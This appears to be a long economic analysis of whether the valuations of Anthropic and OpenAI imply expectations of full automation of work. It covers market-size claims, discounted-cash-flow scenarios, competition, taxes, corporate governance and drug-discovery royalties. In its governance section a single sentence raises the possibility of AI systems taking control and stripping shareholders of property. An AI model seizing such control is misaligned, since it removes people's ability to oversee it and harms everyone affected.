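Anthropic did not formally call this its addressable market. It described its "near-term opportunity" as making these workers more productive and so increasing the value of their work. An investor who treats the $40 trillion as wages that AI companies could capture is assuming more than Anthropic claims in the prospectus, at least for the near term.

SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, claimed a market of $28.5 trillion in its prospectus earlier in the year. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Targets a Valuation Higher Than Meta and Berkshire Combined*, it attributed $26.5 trillion of this to AI, including $22.7 trillion for business applications. The article puts that last figure at roughly 30 times today's entire market for business software, which implies a current market of about $760 billion. Even in the favourable case, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore need more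 revenue than all business software brings in today. They could get some of it from consumers and advertisers, but businesses would probably have to start paying for AI out of the budgets they now spend on staff.

These market figures are poor forecasts of revenue. Airbnb claimed a $3.4 trillion market when it listed in 2020. In 2024, travellers spent about $82 billion through Airbnb (2.4% of that figure), and Airbnb kept about $11 billion as revenue (0.3%). Anthropic alone would need revenue equal to 1.5% of its $40 trillion market figure in the favourable case and 5.7% in the demanding one.

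Anthropic also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and says the true figure could be higher. If all of it fell in the six years from 2026, the impact would average $3.75 trillion a year. In the demanding case, the two companies alone would need to take in more than that in 2036.

### Could wider adoption of today's AI be enough?

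On the most cautious reading, the valuations only require customers to make better use of what AI can already do. *Bubble?* (2026), by the consulting firm Cognizant, presents the best-quantified version of this case. It assesses how far AI could automate or assist with 18,000 tasks in 1,000 jobs listed in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. It values the work AI could perform at $4.5 trillion a year in the United States alone and concludes that returns on AI investment are "within reach".

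Cognizant earns money by helping companies adopt new technology, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The number also includes tasks where AI would only help a worker, which would save an employer much less than the full wage, along with tasks that AI could take over. Cognizant itself mentions an MIT analysis that found 95% of corporate AI projects failing, and says that closing the gap will take "extraordinary effort".

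Even so, the estimate is big enough to support the favourable case. If American employers paid developers a quarter of the $4.5 trillion, they would spend about $1.1 trillion a year, which is what Anthropic and OpenAI together require. The two companies also sell abroad, so they would not need the whole American market. The estimate gives less support to the demanding case, because $4.21 trillion is 94% of the value of all the work Cognizant thinks AI could do in the United States.

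Anthropic's $40 trillion figure allows the same comparison for the whole world. If AI makes knowledge workers 20% more productive, it creates $8 trillion of extra value a year. If customers pay a quarter of that to AI developers, all developers together earn $2 trillion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI would need 56% of this in the favourable case, which is a large share but conceivable for the two leading sellers. In the demanding case, they would need more than twice the $2 trillion.

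To earn $4.21 trillion on the same terms, the two companies would have to raise the productivity of knowledge work by 42% if they had no competitors, and by 84% if competitors took half the market. With gains that large, a tool that assists workers could also replace some of them. If a bank's 1,000 analysts could each do 42% more work with AI, the bank could get 42% more analysis from the same staff, or the same amount from about 700 of them. Its choice would depend on whether it has any use for more analysis. The AI developer might earn the same fee either way, so we can't infer from its revenue how many people keep their jobs.

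Revenue also does not grow in proportion to AI use. Peterson cites OpenAI data showing that companies already using ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating roughly four times as much text by March 2026. He also cites data from Vercel, a cloud platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenAI's volume there nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of that volume at published prices grew by only about 15%. One month on one platform is thin evidence, but it shows how customers can use far more AI without paying much more.

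Damodaran's valuation belongs to a second camp, which holds that the price requires AI to displace a good deal of office work. The market in his valuation is at least $5 trillion, more than six times today's business software market. Peterson calculates that at the spring valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI would need 56% of a $5 trillion market in the demanding case and 15% in the favourable case. At the autumn valuations, they would need 84% and 22%. Doubling the market to $10 trillion halves these shares, but it is hard to see how customers would spend that much a year on AI software and services unless these did much of the work that employees do now.

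Anthropic's own plans fit this second position better than the first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) takes the core of the business plan to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. By his account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic therefore doesn't expect to rely on the abilities its models already have. Its shareholders might still do well if recursive self-improvement fails for everyone, because Anthropic would then keep selling roughly today's models without competition from better ones.

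In the favourable case, with a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, adoption and moderate improvement in AI can justify the listing price without mass replacement of workers. The demanding case, with a 15% required return and a 25% margin, needs AI to do a large part of the world's office work, so investors who use those assumptions probably have to believe in mass replacement to pay that price.

### How likely can full automation be at this price?

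A third view is that the market badly underprices full automation. One can test this by reversing the calculation, starting with what a company would be worth under full automation and working out the highest probability of that outcome consistent with its share price.

Suppose that ten years from now AI can do nearly all paid work, and that Anthropic's revenue becomes 10% of Wachter and Wachter's $52 trillion. That is $5.2 trillion a year. A 40% margin leaves $2.08 trillion for shareholders in the first full year after automation, and the amount then grows by 2% a year. With a discount rate of 10%, the whole stream is worth

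$2.08 trillion / (0.10 − 0.02) = $26 trillion at the end of year ten, and

$26 trillion / 1.10¹⁰ = $10 trillion today.

If investors give this scenario a probability p, it contributes p × $10 trillion to the price. Anthropic can't be worth less than zero in the other scenarios, so at a price of $1.5 trillion, p can be at most 15%.

The ceiling depends heavily on the share of the $52 trillion that Anthropic captures and on when automation arrives:

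| Anthropic's share of $52 trillion | Automation in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 46% | 75% | No ceiling |
| 5% | 19% | 30% | 78% |
| 10% | 9% | 15% | 39% |
| 20% | 5% | 7% | 19% |

In the top right cell, full automation would be worth only about $0.8 trillion today, so even certainty would not justify the price.

The ceiling on the probability of full automation drops quickly if Anthropic is also worth something as an ordinary business. If the company is worth $1 trillion on average in the other scenarios, full automation only has to account for the remaining $0.5 trillion, and its probability is 5.5%. Using Damodaran's $1.35 trillion for the other scenarios lowers the probability to less than 2%. By 3 December, the share price had risen enough to raise the original 15% ceiling to 22%.

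Using the 15% discount rate from the demanding case in this test would be a mistake, because it would count the risk of failure twice. The 15% rate already allows for the chance that the company fails, and the futures in which Anthropic fails are already included in 1 − p. The higher rate would cut the value of the scenario from $10 trillion to about $4 trillion and raise the ceiling to 38%. A rate somewhat above 10% could still make sense if Anthropic might lose its position to a rival after automation, since p doesn't account for that.

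Changing two other inputs would move the ceiling in opposite directions. The $52 trillion is probably too high, because it values 300 million extra workers at today's pay. At $175,000 each, all the knowledge work in Anthropic's $40 trillion is equivalent to about 230 million workers, so AI would more than double the supply and the price would fall. If the price halved, the ceiling would rise to 30%. But an economy without a shortage of workers might grow much faster than 2% a year. If Anthropic's cash flow grew by 5% a year instead, the scenario would be worth $16 trillion and the ceiling would fall to 9%.

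The ceiling is also a probability inferred from a price, so like all such probabilities it reflects both how likely investors think a future is and how much they would value money in it. If investors valued a dollar after full automation only a third as highly as a dollar in other futures, because they expected to be rich, a ceiling of 15% would be compatible with their thinking full automation was 35% likely. If they valued it three times as highly, because they expected to lose their jobs, they could think full automation was at most about 6% likely. The true range is probably narrower, since a 10% discount rate already includes some compensation for risk.

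These ceilings are low compared with what some AI executives predict. Wachter and Wachter report that Amodei now expects his country of geniuses in roughly 2028. If full automation were two years away and Anthropic took 10% of the $52 trillion, that scenario would be worth over $21 trillion today, and the listing price would be consistent with a probability of at most 7%. They also cite Musk's May 2026 prediction that AI would surpass the combined intelligence of all humans within five years. An investor who saw a 50% chance of full automation in five years, with Anthropic taking a 10% share, should have been willing to pay at least $8 trillion for the company.

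Neither man was talking about share prices, but anyone who accepts their forecasts and the 10% share has to conclude that Anthropic's shares are far too cheap. Technology companies don't seem to be planning for Amodei's future either. The future he describes goes well beyond the most extreme scenario in Wachter and Wachter's model of data-centre spending.

The weak point in the underpricing argument is the 10% share. With a 2% share, an investor could give full automation within ten years a 75% chance and still pay no more than the listing price. The price alone therefore doesn't show whether investors doubt that full automation is coming, or expect it but think that competition, governments or the owners of chips and land will take most of the gains.

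### Shares of companies whose work AI could do

If investors expected AI to replace a great deal of office work, that expectation should also affect the share prices of companies that sell such work or the software for it. Some of those prices fell sharply in early 2026, according to an account in *The Economist* quoted in Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. American software shares were a third below their peak of the previous year, and IBM's shares fell 13% on 23 February alone. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was almost unchanged from the end of 2025.

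Investors had worried for years that AI would disappoint. Then new tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, made some of them worry that AI would work well enough to destroy the businesses of software, accounting and legal services companies.

One trigger was a widely read post by Citrini Research, an investment newsletter, which called it "a scenario" and not a forecast. In the scenario, companies start laying off staff in early 2026 because AI can do their work. Profits and share prices rise, and the S&P 500 approaches 8,000 by October 2026. The companies reinvest their profits in AI computing, while white-collar workers move into worse-paid jobs and wage growth collapses. Citrini calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy because machines do not buy consumer goods.

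The sell-off is weaker evidence for this scenario than it may look, because AI could push a software company's shares down without replacing labour. Its customers might use AI to write their own programs and still keep every employee. They might also buy less software because they have fewer employees, and only that would be a sign of labour replacement. The flat index suggests that investors expected profits to move from some companies to others, rather than a collapse in consumer spending, which would hurt nearly all companies. But a flat index doesn't rule out Citrini's story, in which share prices rise for months before the trouble starts.

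For companies that sell professional work, it isn't clear whether AI should raise or lower the share price. Suppose an accounting firm has revenue of $100 million and a payroll of $70 million, and AI that costs $10 million a year would let it do the same work with half the staff.

| | Before AI | Firm keeps its prices | Clients demand the same 15% margin as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $100 million | $71 million |
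| Staff | $70 million | $35 million | $35 million |
| AI | None | $10 million | $10 million |
| Other costs | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Profit | $15 million | $40 million | $11 million |

The firm's profit more than doubles if it can keep its prices and falls by more than a quarter if competition forces it to pass on the savings. If clients use AI to do their own accounts, the firm may have no profit. Half the staff lose their jobs in both AI columns, so investors who were certain about the job losses could still disagree about what the shares are worth.

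Investors seem to have changed their minds about whether AI is more likely to cut companies' labour costs or replace their products. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) measured how much of each American company's work generative AI could affect. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, shares in the more exposed companies earned about 0.4% a day more than shares in the less exposed ones. Investors at that time apparently expected AI mainly to save exposed companies money on labour. The sell-off of 2026 suggests that they had come to believe AI could replace what at least some of these companies sell. The comparison is loose, because the study covers the whole market and the sell-off was concentrated in a few industries.

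Shortly after the sell-off, the Kent Clark Center asked its panel of finance experts whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the current stock market valuations of companies with a large percentage of white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed and 29% disagreed, including 8% who strongly disagreed. The answers do not show whether the experts expected a boom, because the question asked only about its effects. Disagreeing also does not imply that workers would be safe, as the accounting firm's higher profit illustrates.

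Anil Kashyap, an economist at the Center, objected mainly to the speed of the Citrini scenario. He wrote that it "assumes large organizations respond way, way more quickly than is plausible", and asked readers whether their own employer could change direction so fast. If he is right, accounting firms face less of a threat, but shares in AI developers are also worth less. If employers delayed full automation from ten years away to twenty, Anthropic's 10% share of it would be worth $3.9 trillion today instead of $10 trillion.

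## Would shareholders keep the gains from full automation?

Full automation could make the world far richer without making AI shareholders rich. When a technology makes work cheaper, its maker may keep the saving as profit, but suppliers can also take it by charging more, customers by paying less, and governments by raising taxes. So the 10% share that Anthropic captured in the example above could be much too high.

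### The share of spending that reaches developers

Peterson breaks the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic into three parts:

R = S × c × s

S is what final customers spend in a year on AI software and services, including work that AI completes for them. The fraction of S that reaches AI model developers is c, and the share of that money that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic is s. For example, if a client pays an accounting firm $100 for an audit, and the firm spends $20 of that on AI models, c is 20%. If half of the $20 goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, s is 50% and they receive $10.

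Peterson calculates the share of spending (c × s) that the two companies would need in 2036 to justify their spring valuations. The last two columns show the same calculation for Anthropic's listing price and OpenAI's November valuation.

| Yearly customer spending | Spring, demanding case | Spring, favourable case | Autumn, demanding case | Autumn, favourable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 139.5% | 36.6% | 210% | 56% |
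| $5 trillion | 55.8% | 14.7% | 84% | 22% |
| $10 trillion | 27.9% | 7.3% | 42% | 11% |

A share above 100% is possible only if the companies also earn money elsewhere, for example from advertising. For scale, Peterson cites a Gartner forecast of $1.04 trillion of AI software and services spending in 2026, though Gartner defines the categories differently. If spending were $5 trillion, the spring valuations would require developers to receive about three quarters of it in the demanding case, and OpenAI and Anthropic to take three quarters of the developers' share. In the favourable case, developers would need to receive 30% of spending, and the two companies would need half of that.

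A developer can raise c by selling finished work instead of access to a model, but finished work usually has a lower profit margin. If an AI company receives $20 for model access and keeps 40%, it earns $8. If it takes over the whole $100 audit and keeps 15.6%, as Accenture does, it earns $15.60. Its revenue grows fivefold, but its cash flow slightly less than doubles. Peterson notes that a services business as large as Accenture would supply only about 3% of the yearly cash flow either developer needs in the demanding case.

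### Rivals, open models and customers who switch

A developer can charge only for its advantage over the customer's next best option. Suppose the best AI model saves an employer $100 on a task, while an older model saves $90 and costs $10. The employer comes out $80 ahead with the older model, so it will pay at most $20 for the best one. If the older model improves until it also saves $100, the most the employer will pay for the best one falls to $10, and the leading developer's revenue halves even though AI still does the task.

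The next best option is often an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two papers that find prices 70% to 90% lower for open-weight models than for equally capable closed ones. He also cites evidence that open models' share of one marketplace changes with their relative price and abilities, which suggests that they compete with closed models. In his own data, the stocks of AI-related US technology companies seem to do worse around open releases, but he considers these results too noisy to support much confidence.

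Open models have limits as competitors. They tend to lag behind the best closed models, and Peterson points out that a company offering one still needs computing power, private data and systems for serving customers. Developers that give models away may also stop once they catch up with the leaders.

Switching between closed models is easy too. Many of Anthropic's large customers reportedly have no long-term contract, and two customers each accounted for 12% of its 2025 revenue. Mowshowitz partly attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, a few months of weaker products helped slow revenue growth, while the valuations depend mostly on profits more than ten years away.

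### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on many tests, at a much lower price. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 27 January, as investors considered what cheap AI would do to their shares, Nvidia's stock fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

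News that AI had become cheaper was good for almost everyone who wanted to use it, but Nvidia's shareholders lost money because many investors concluded that developers would need fewer of its chips. Investors could also have reasonably concluded that total demand for chips would rise, since customers might use much more AI at lower prices.

Demand did rise. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew from $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the crash to $75.2 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year. Its shares were back above their pre-crash price by June 2025, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion.

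Investors may have been right to worry about DeepSeek despite the recovery, because the greater demand for chips may have had other causes. The recovery is also weak evidence about the profits of AI developers, which compete with DeepSeek directly. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares at the time. Two months later, OpenAI announced a funding round at $300 billion, roughly double its previous valuation, so its investors evidently did not think cheap rivals would ruin it.

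### Suppliers and complementary assets

If developers compete intensely while their suppliers face little competition, the suppliers can raise prices and take much of the profit. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, about 159% of its revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power and develop rival models. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that cloud companies could favour their own products in pricing, placement or access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The cloud companies depend on a few chip makers, especially TSMC in Taiwan. OpenAI also owes Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total.

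Other companies own the resources a developer needs to turn its technology into a product. The economist David Teece called these resources "complementary assets" in 1986, and included factories, distribution networks and service staff. One of his examples was EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner. EMI lacked the sales and support network that American hospitals expected, and it left the business within about eight years, while General Electric and other rivals prospered.

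Robots would be an important complementary asset under full automation, since much paid work is physical. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, dropped OpenAI's models in 2025 and began to develop its own because it wanted AI designed specifically for its machines. Peterson sees this as a limit on the gains that model developers can capture. A robot maker that develops its own AI might earn a great deal from automation without paying OpenAI anything.

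### What innovators have kept in the past

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated how much of the value of new technology goes to innovators as profit beyond a normal return on their investment. He compared productivity growth with profit margins in US business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Margins rose only a little when productivity grew faster, but they should have risen strongly if innovators kept most of the value they created. He concludes that innovators initially keep about 7% of the gain and that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals copy them. Over the life of an innovation, he estimates that they keep 2.2% of its value to society, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3% across his estimates.

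The estimate is rough. Nordhaus could not measure the initial share and the rate of decline together, so he took the 20% from studies of patent renewals. His estimate is also an average across industries that differ widely. Drug companies keep a substantial part of the value of new medicines, while rapid productivity growth in farming did little to raise the profits of farmers or equipment makers.

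Nordhaus applied his result to the dot-com boom and calculated that faster innovation could justify a $5.8 trillion rise in the value of "new economy" companies if they kept most of the gains (90% in his text, half in a footnote). This was close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only 7%, the justified rise was $410 billion, so investors could have been right about the internet's importance and still have paid far too much.

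The same reasoning greatly raises the earlier estimate of how likely full automation could be, given Anthropic's listing price. That estimate assumed that Anthropic would receive 10% of the $52 trillion in extra output as revenue and turn 40% of that into cash, so it alone would keep 4% of the gain. If all AI innovators together kept 2.2%, they would earn about $1.14 trillion a year. If Anthropic received a third of that, full automation in ten years would make it worth $1.8 trillion today instead of $10 trillion. The listing price would then be compatible with an 82% chance of full automation, rather than 15%.

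The best reason to expect AI developers to keep more is that computing power may be scarce. Nordhaus attributes the low share partly to how easily information is copied. AI models are also easy to copy, but running them takes chips and electricity. Suppose an AI system can do a job that pays $175,000 a year, using $20,000 worth of computing. With plenty of chips, competition would push the price towards $20,000, and most of the saving would go to customers. If there were only enough chips to replace one worker in ten, employers would bid against each other, and the price could approach $175,000.

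Whoever controls the computing power would collect most of that difference. Anthropic's enormous purchase commitments would be a burden if demand were weak, but they could become very valuable if they let it buy capacity at today's prices. If Anthropic had to renegotiate them, cloud companies and chip makers could take the gain. High prices would also encourage companies to build more chip factories and power plants, so a shortage might end before the years that account for most of the valuation.

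A developer could also keep more of the gains if it had a lasting lead, for example because its AI improved itself faster than its rivals' did. It could then charge far more than $20 for the $100 task in the example. But Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would lose to its rivals without this kind of self-improvement. If he is right, at least one rival might achieve it too. Self-improvement at several companies would make AI better without giving any of them much power over prices.

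### Taxes, price controls and public ownership

Governments would have a motive and the means to take a large part of an AI windfall. Individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue, and much of that comes from wages. If AI replaced most workers, the government would lose much of this revenue just as more people needed its support. Higher taxes on AI profits are therefore more likely under full automation than in the ordinary scenarios, so an investor should subtract them from the full-automation payoff in particular.

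Governments have taxed some profits at very high rates. Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and owns about two thirds of Equinor, its largest oil company. During the Second World War, the United States taxed profits above a normal level at up to 95%. If Anthropic's cash flow under full automation is worth $10 trillion today, an additional 50% tax cuts this to $5 trillion, and the highest probability of full automation consistent with the listing price rises from 15% to 30%. An additional 95% tax leaves $0.5 trillion, too little to justify the price even if full automation were certain.

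Price controls could have a similar effect. American regulators typically set electricity prices so that a utility earns about 10% a year on its shareholders' investment. If shareholders had invested $1 trillion in an AI company under the same rule, the company would earn about $100 billion a year instead of the more than $2 trillion in the example, and its customers would keep the difference.

Outright confiscation is less likely in the United States because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but this does not apply to ordinary taxes. The government can also become a shareholder by agreement, as it did in August 2025 when it took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. However, rich AI companies could lobby against new taxes, and governments may hesitate to weaken their own companies when they are competing with foreign rivals.

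A government can reduce an AI company's revenue without passing a new law. In February 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied. The government later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic warns that similar actions could follow.

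### What the companies have promised

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not limit its profits, although the company warns that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Under Delaware law, directors must balance profit against other interests, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. People who lose their jobs to AI cannot use that duty to claim a share of the profits.

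The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's board, takes no money from other shareholders because its special share pays nothing. The directors it elects could still vote to cut prices or hold back a model, but the trust's power to bring this about is limited. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of seven directors on its own and nominates a fourth, whose appointment needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

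Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If it issues new shares for this, other shareholders' stakes shrink by about 5%. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth does not reduce other shareholders' stakes.

In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. It also advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived.

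A cap of this kind affects only the most extreme scenarios. Suppose someone had invested in OpenAI at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion, with her return capped at ten times her investment. The cap would make no difference in an ordinary success. But if full automation made OpenAI worth $26 trillion after ten years, as in the earlier Anthropic example, she would lose more than half of her gain to the cap.

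OpenAI replaced the capped shares with ordinary ones when it reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, those directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety and security. The foundation's stake gives the public a claim on OpenAI's success without reducing the payout on each other share.

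Whatever a company's legal structure, its shareholders might receive enormous sums that added little to their lives if automation made most goods nearly free. Investors would therefore pay little for that prospect today. Shareholders might also lose their property altogether if AI systems took control.

### Low valuations and optimism about AI

An investor could be certain that full automation will arrive in ten years, expect it to go well for humanity, and still refuse to pay Anthropic's listing price. If innovators keep as small a share of the gains as Nordhaus found, and Anthropic gets a third of that share, the company is worth $1.8 trillion today. An additional 50% tax on its profits lowers this to $0.9 trillion, below the listing price of $1.5 trillion. An investor who expected AI to stall, but thought Anthropic would dominate a smaller market, might value the company more highly.

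A low valuation is therefore weak evidence that investors doubt AI's abilities or fear its effects, and a high valuation may be partly due to investors expecting a few companies to keep prices high.

Comparing the shares of different companies can show whether investors expect full automation only if some listed company would collect the gains. If chip makers collect them, their shares should do better than those of AI developers. If the gains go to households through lower prices, they may not show up in any company's share price, although the prospect of them should still raise real interest rates.

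## Are rapid scientific progress and much longer lives in the price?

If AI helps a drug company develop a treatment that saves a million lives, the AI developer earns a fee for the use of its model. It earns more if its contract includes a royalty or if it owns the drug. The extra years of life are probably worth far more than the drug's sales, but that value goes to patients rather than shareholders. An investor can therefore expect AI to transform medicine and still see no reason to pay more for AI shares.

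### Selling tools to scientists

So far, Anthropic's income from science seems to come from selling tools. Nine of the ten largest drug companies use Claude (pharmaphorum, *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc*, 2026). Novo Nordisk plans to use Claude Science, Anthropic's software for researchers (Jensen, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*, September 2026).

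Anthropic must have had little or no science income from royalties or product sales in 2025, because usage fees and subscriptions made up almost all of its revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Customers who paid by usage brought in about $3.8 billion and subscribers $789 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). These figures include drug companies' payments for Claude but don't separate them from payments by other customers, such as banks or programmers. Subscriptions and model use were still the main sources of revenue in 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

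Drug companies' research budgets limit how much AI developers can earn by selling them research tools. The big drug companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. If they spent a quarter of the higher figure on AI, all developers together would receive $50 billion a year. Even if Anthropic received all of it, that would be only about 8% of the roughly $600 billion in revenue it needs in year ten to justify its listing price in the favourable case.

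Research outside medicine is a much larger market. The world spends very roughly $3 trillion a year on research and development of all kinds, and a quarter of that would be $750 billion. But much of this spending pays for software development and other knowledge work already included in the earlier estimates of AI's market, so adding it as a separate source of revenue would count the same customers twice.

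### Owning part of the discoveries

A developer could earn more by taking a share of the income from discoveries scientists make with its models. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, proposed licensing, intellectual-property agreements and prices that depend on results. Peterson treats this as evidence that OpenAI is considering such income, but OpenAI has not announced the royalty rates or sales needed to value that income.

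OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, shows why the contract matters. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments for making proteins, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them. The partners reported a 40% cut in production costs for one protein system. Ginkgo now sells a reaction mix based on the work. Peterson notes that any royalty or ownership share for OpenAI depends on terms the companies have not made public. OpenAI may have earned only payment for the use of its model, or nothing at all.

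Anthropic has brought some of this work in-house. In April it acquired Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten employees, reportedly for just over $400 million in shares. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push*, puts the cost to existing shareholders at about 0.1% of the company. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* (2026) traces the price to an anonymous source. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme* reports that Anthropic confirmed the acquisition but declined to comment on the price.

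Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed proteins that stick to 14 of 15 chosen targets, and that two outside laboratories made and tested them. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Turner's *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (2026), also claims the discovery of a "molecular machine" that might become a gene-editing tool. Both results are a long way from a medicine. Regulators first approved a treatment based on CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, in late 2023, eleven years after researchers had shown how to use the tool.

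Anthropic doesn't seem to be planning to become a drug company. Its drug programmes focus on diseases the industry considers unprofitable and stop before human trials. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, told Reuters that Anthropic was not running clinical trials for now, partly because of concerns about competition. Customers might worry that Anthropic will learn from their drug programmes, even though it walls off their data. Anthropic would therefore risk some of its income from tools if it tried to own more of the drugs.

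Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet owns, goes further by developing its own drug candidates. It could collect the full profit from a successful drug, but it also has to pay for the failures. Reuters reports that it has postponed its target for beginning human trials to the end of 2026. Any profits would go to Alphabet's shareholders, so they are no reason to pay more for Anthropic or OpenAI.

The best evidence that drug companies will share their gains is Eli Lilly's deal with Insilico Medicine, a smaller AI company that designs drugs. Lilly agreed to pay up to $2.75 billion to expand the two companies' work together, according to BioSpace. Much of the money in such deals usually depends on whether the drugs pass agreed milestones. A company that supplies a general-purpose model to many rival laboratories may have less bargaining power than Insilico, which specialises in drug design.

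### How much could drug royalties bring in?

Anthropic expects the world to spend more than $2 trillion on medicines in 2026, according to pharmaphorum. Suppose that drugs developed with Anthropic's models made up a quarter of those sales, and that Anthropic received a 5% royalty on them. It would collect

$2 trillion × 0.25 × 0.05 = $25 billion a year.

Royalties cost little to collect, so nearly all of this would be cash flow before tax. To justify its listing price, Anthropic needs cash flow in year ten of about $240 billion in the favourable case and $569 billion in the demanding one.

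| Anthropic's claim on drug sales | Income per year | Share of cash flow needed, favourable case | Share needed, demanding case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% royalty on a tenth of sales | $4 billion | 2% | 1% |
| 5% royalty on a quarter of sales | $25 billion | 10% | 4% |
| 10% royalty on half of sales | $100 billion | 42% | 18% |
| Owns drugs with a quarter of sales, keeps 25% as cash | $125 billion | 52% | 22% |

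At a discount rate of 10%, the $25 billion a year would be worth about $120 billion today, or 8% of the listing price, if it began after ten years and then grew by 2% a year. Drug spending will probably grow over those ten years, and growth of 5% a year would raise the contribution to 13%. The last two rows would justify a large part of the price, but they assume a stake in the world's medicines far larger than any in the announced deals.

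Even the modest rows may be too optimistic for the 2030s, because drugs take so long to reach patients. According to The Decoder, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan says a finished drug candidate now takes about twelve years to reach approval, and he thinks AI could reduce this to seven or eight. A candidate ready in 2028 would then reach the market around 2035 or 2036. At today's pace it would arrive in 2040, after the valuation's ten years of separate forecasts.

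Faster development would lengthen a drug's patent-protected sales by much less than the development time saved. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. If a company files when it has a finished candidate and then spends 12 years on development, it has 8 years left. American law can restore up to 5 years lost to testing and review, for a total of 13. If development took 7.5 years instead, the company would have 12.5 years left, but restoration could raise that only to 14, because the law caps the restored patent at 14 years after approval. Cutting 4.5 years from development would therefore add only about one year of protected sales.

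The main gain is that sales start sooner. At a 10% discount rate, and with the same sales each year, a successful drug would be worth about 60% more at the start of development. Narasimhan also thinks AI could raise the share of candidates that succeed from 8% to 16%. With both improvements, the expected sales from one candidate would be worth about 3.2 times as much as now.

That would be an enormous improvement for the drug industry, and AI developers could bargain for a share of the gain. But competition between developers would limit what they could charge. Drug companies might also spend much of the gain competing with each other, since more successful drug candidates would mean more rival treatments for the same diseases.

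### How fast could medicine advance?

Amodei's forecast goes far beyond Narasimhan's. In an essay quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, he predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century and suggests that a compressed twenty-first century could double it again, to about 150 years. Anthropic itself wants to shorten research and development in the life sciences by a factor of ten, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026).

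Optimists argue that trials are slow partly because most new drugs are only slightly better than the old ones, and small effects are hard to detect. A drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients in its trial. Pfizer and BioNTech had a Covid-19 vaccine authorised eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, helped by a large effect, many infections and quick regulatory review. If AI finds drugs that work extremely well, the average length of past trials may be a poor guide to how long new ones will take.

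Asimov Press replies that many bottlenecks in biology are physical. Researchers still often cannot predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein when they put it into a bacterium. They have to run the experiment, and AI models would need the results of many such experiments to learn to predict this. Amodei acknowledges that organisms grow slowly and that clinical trials take time.

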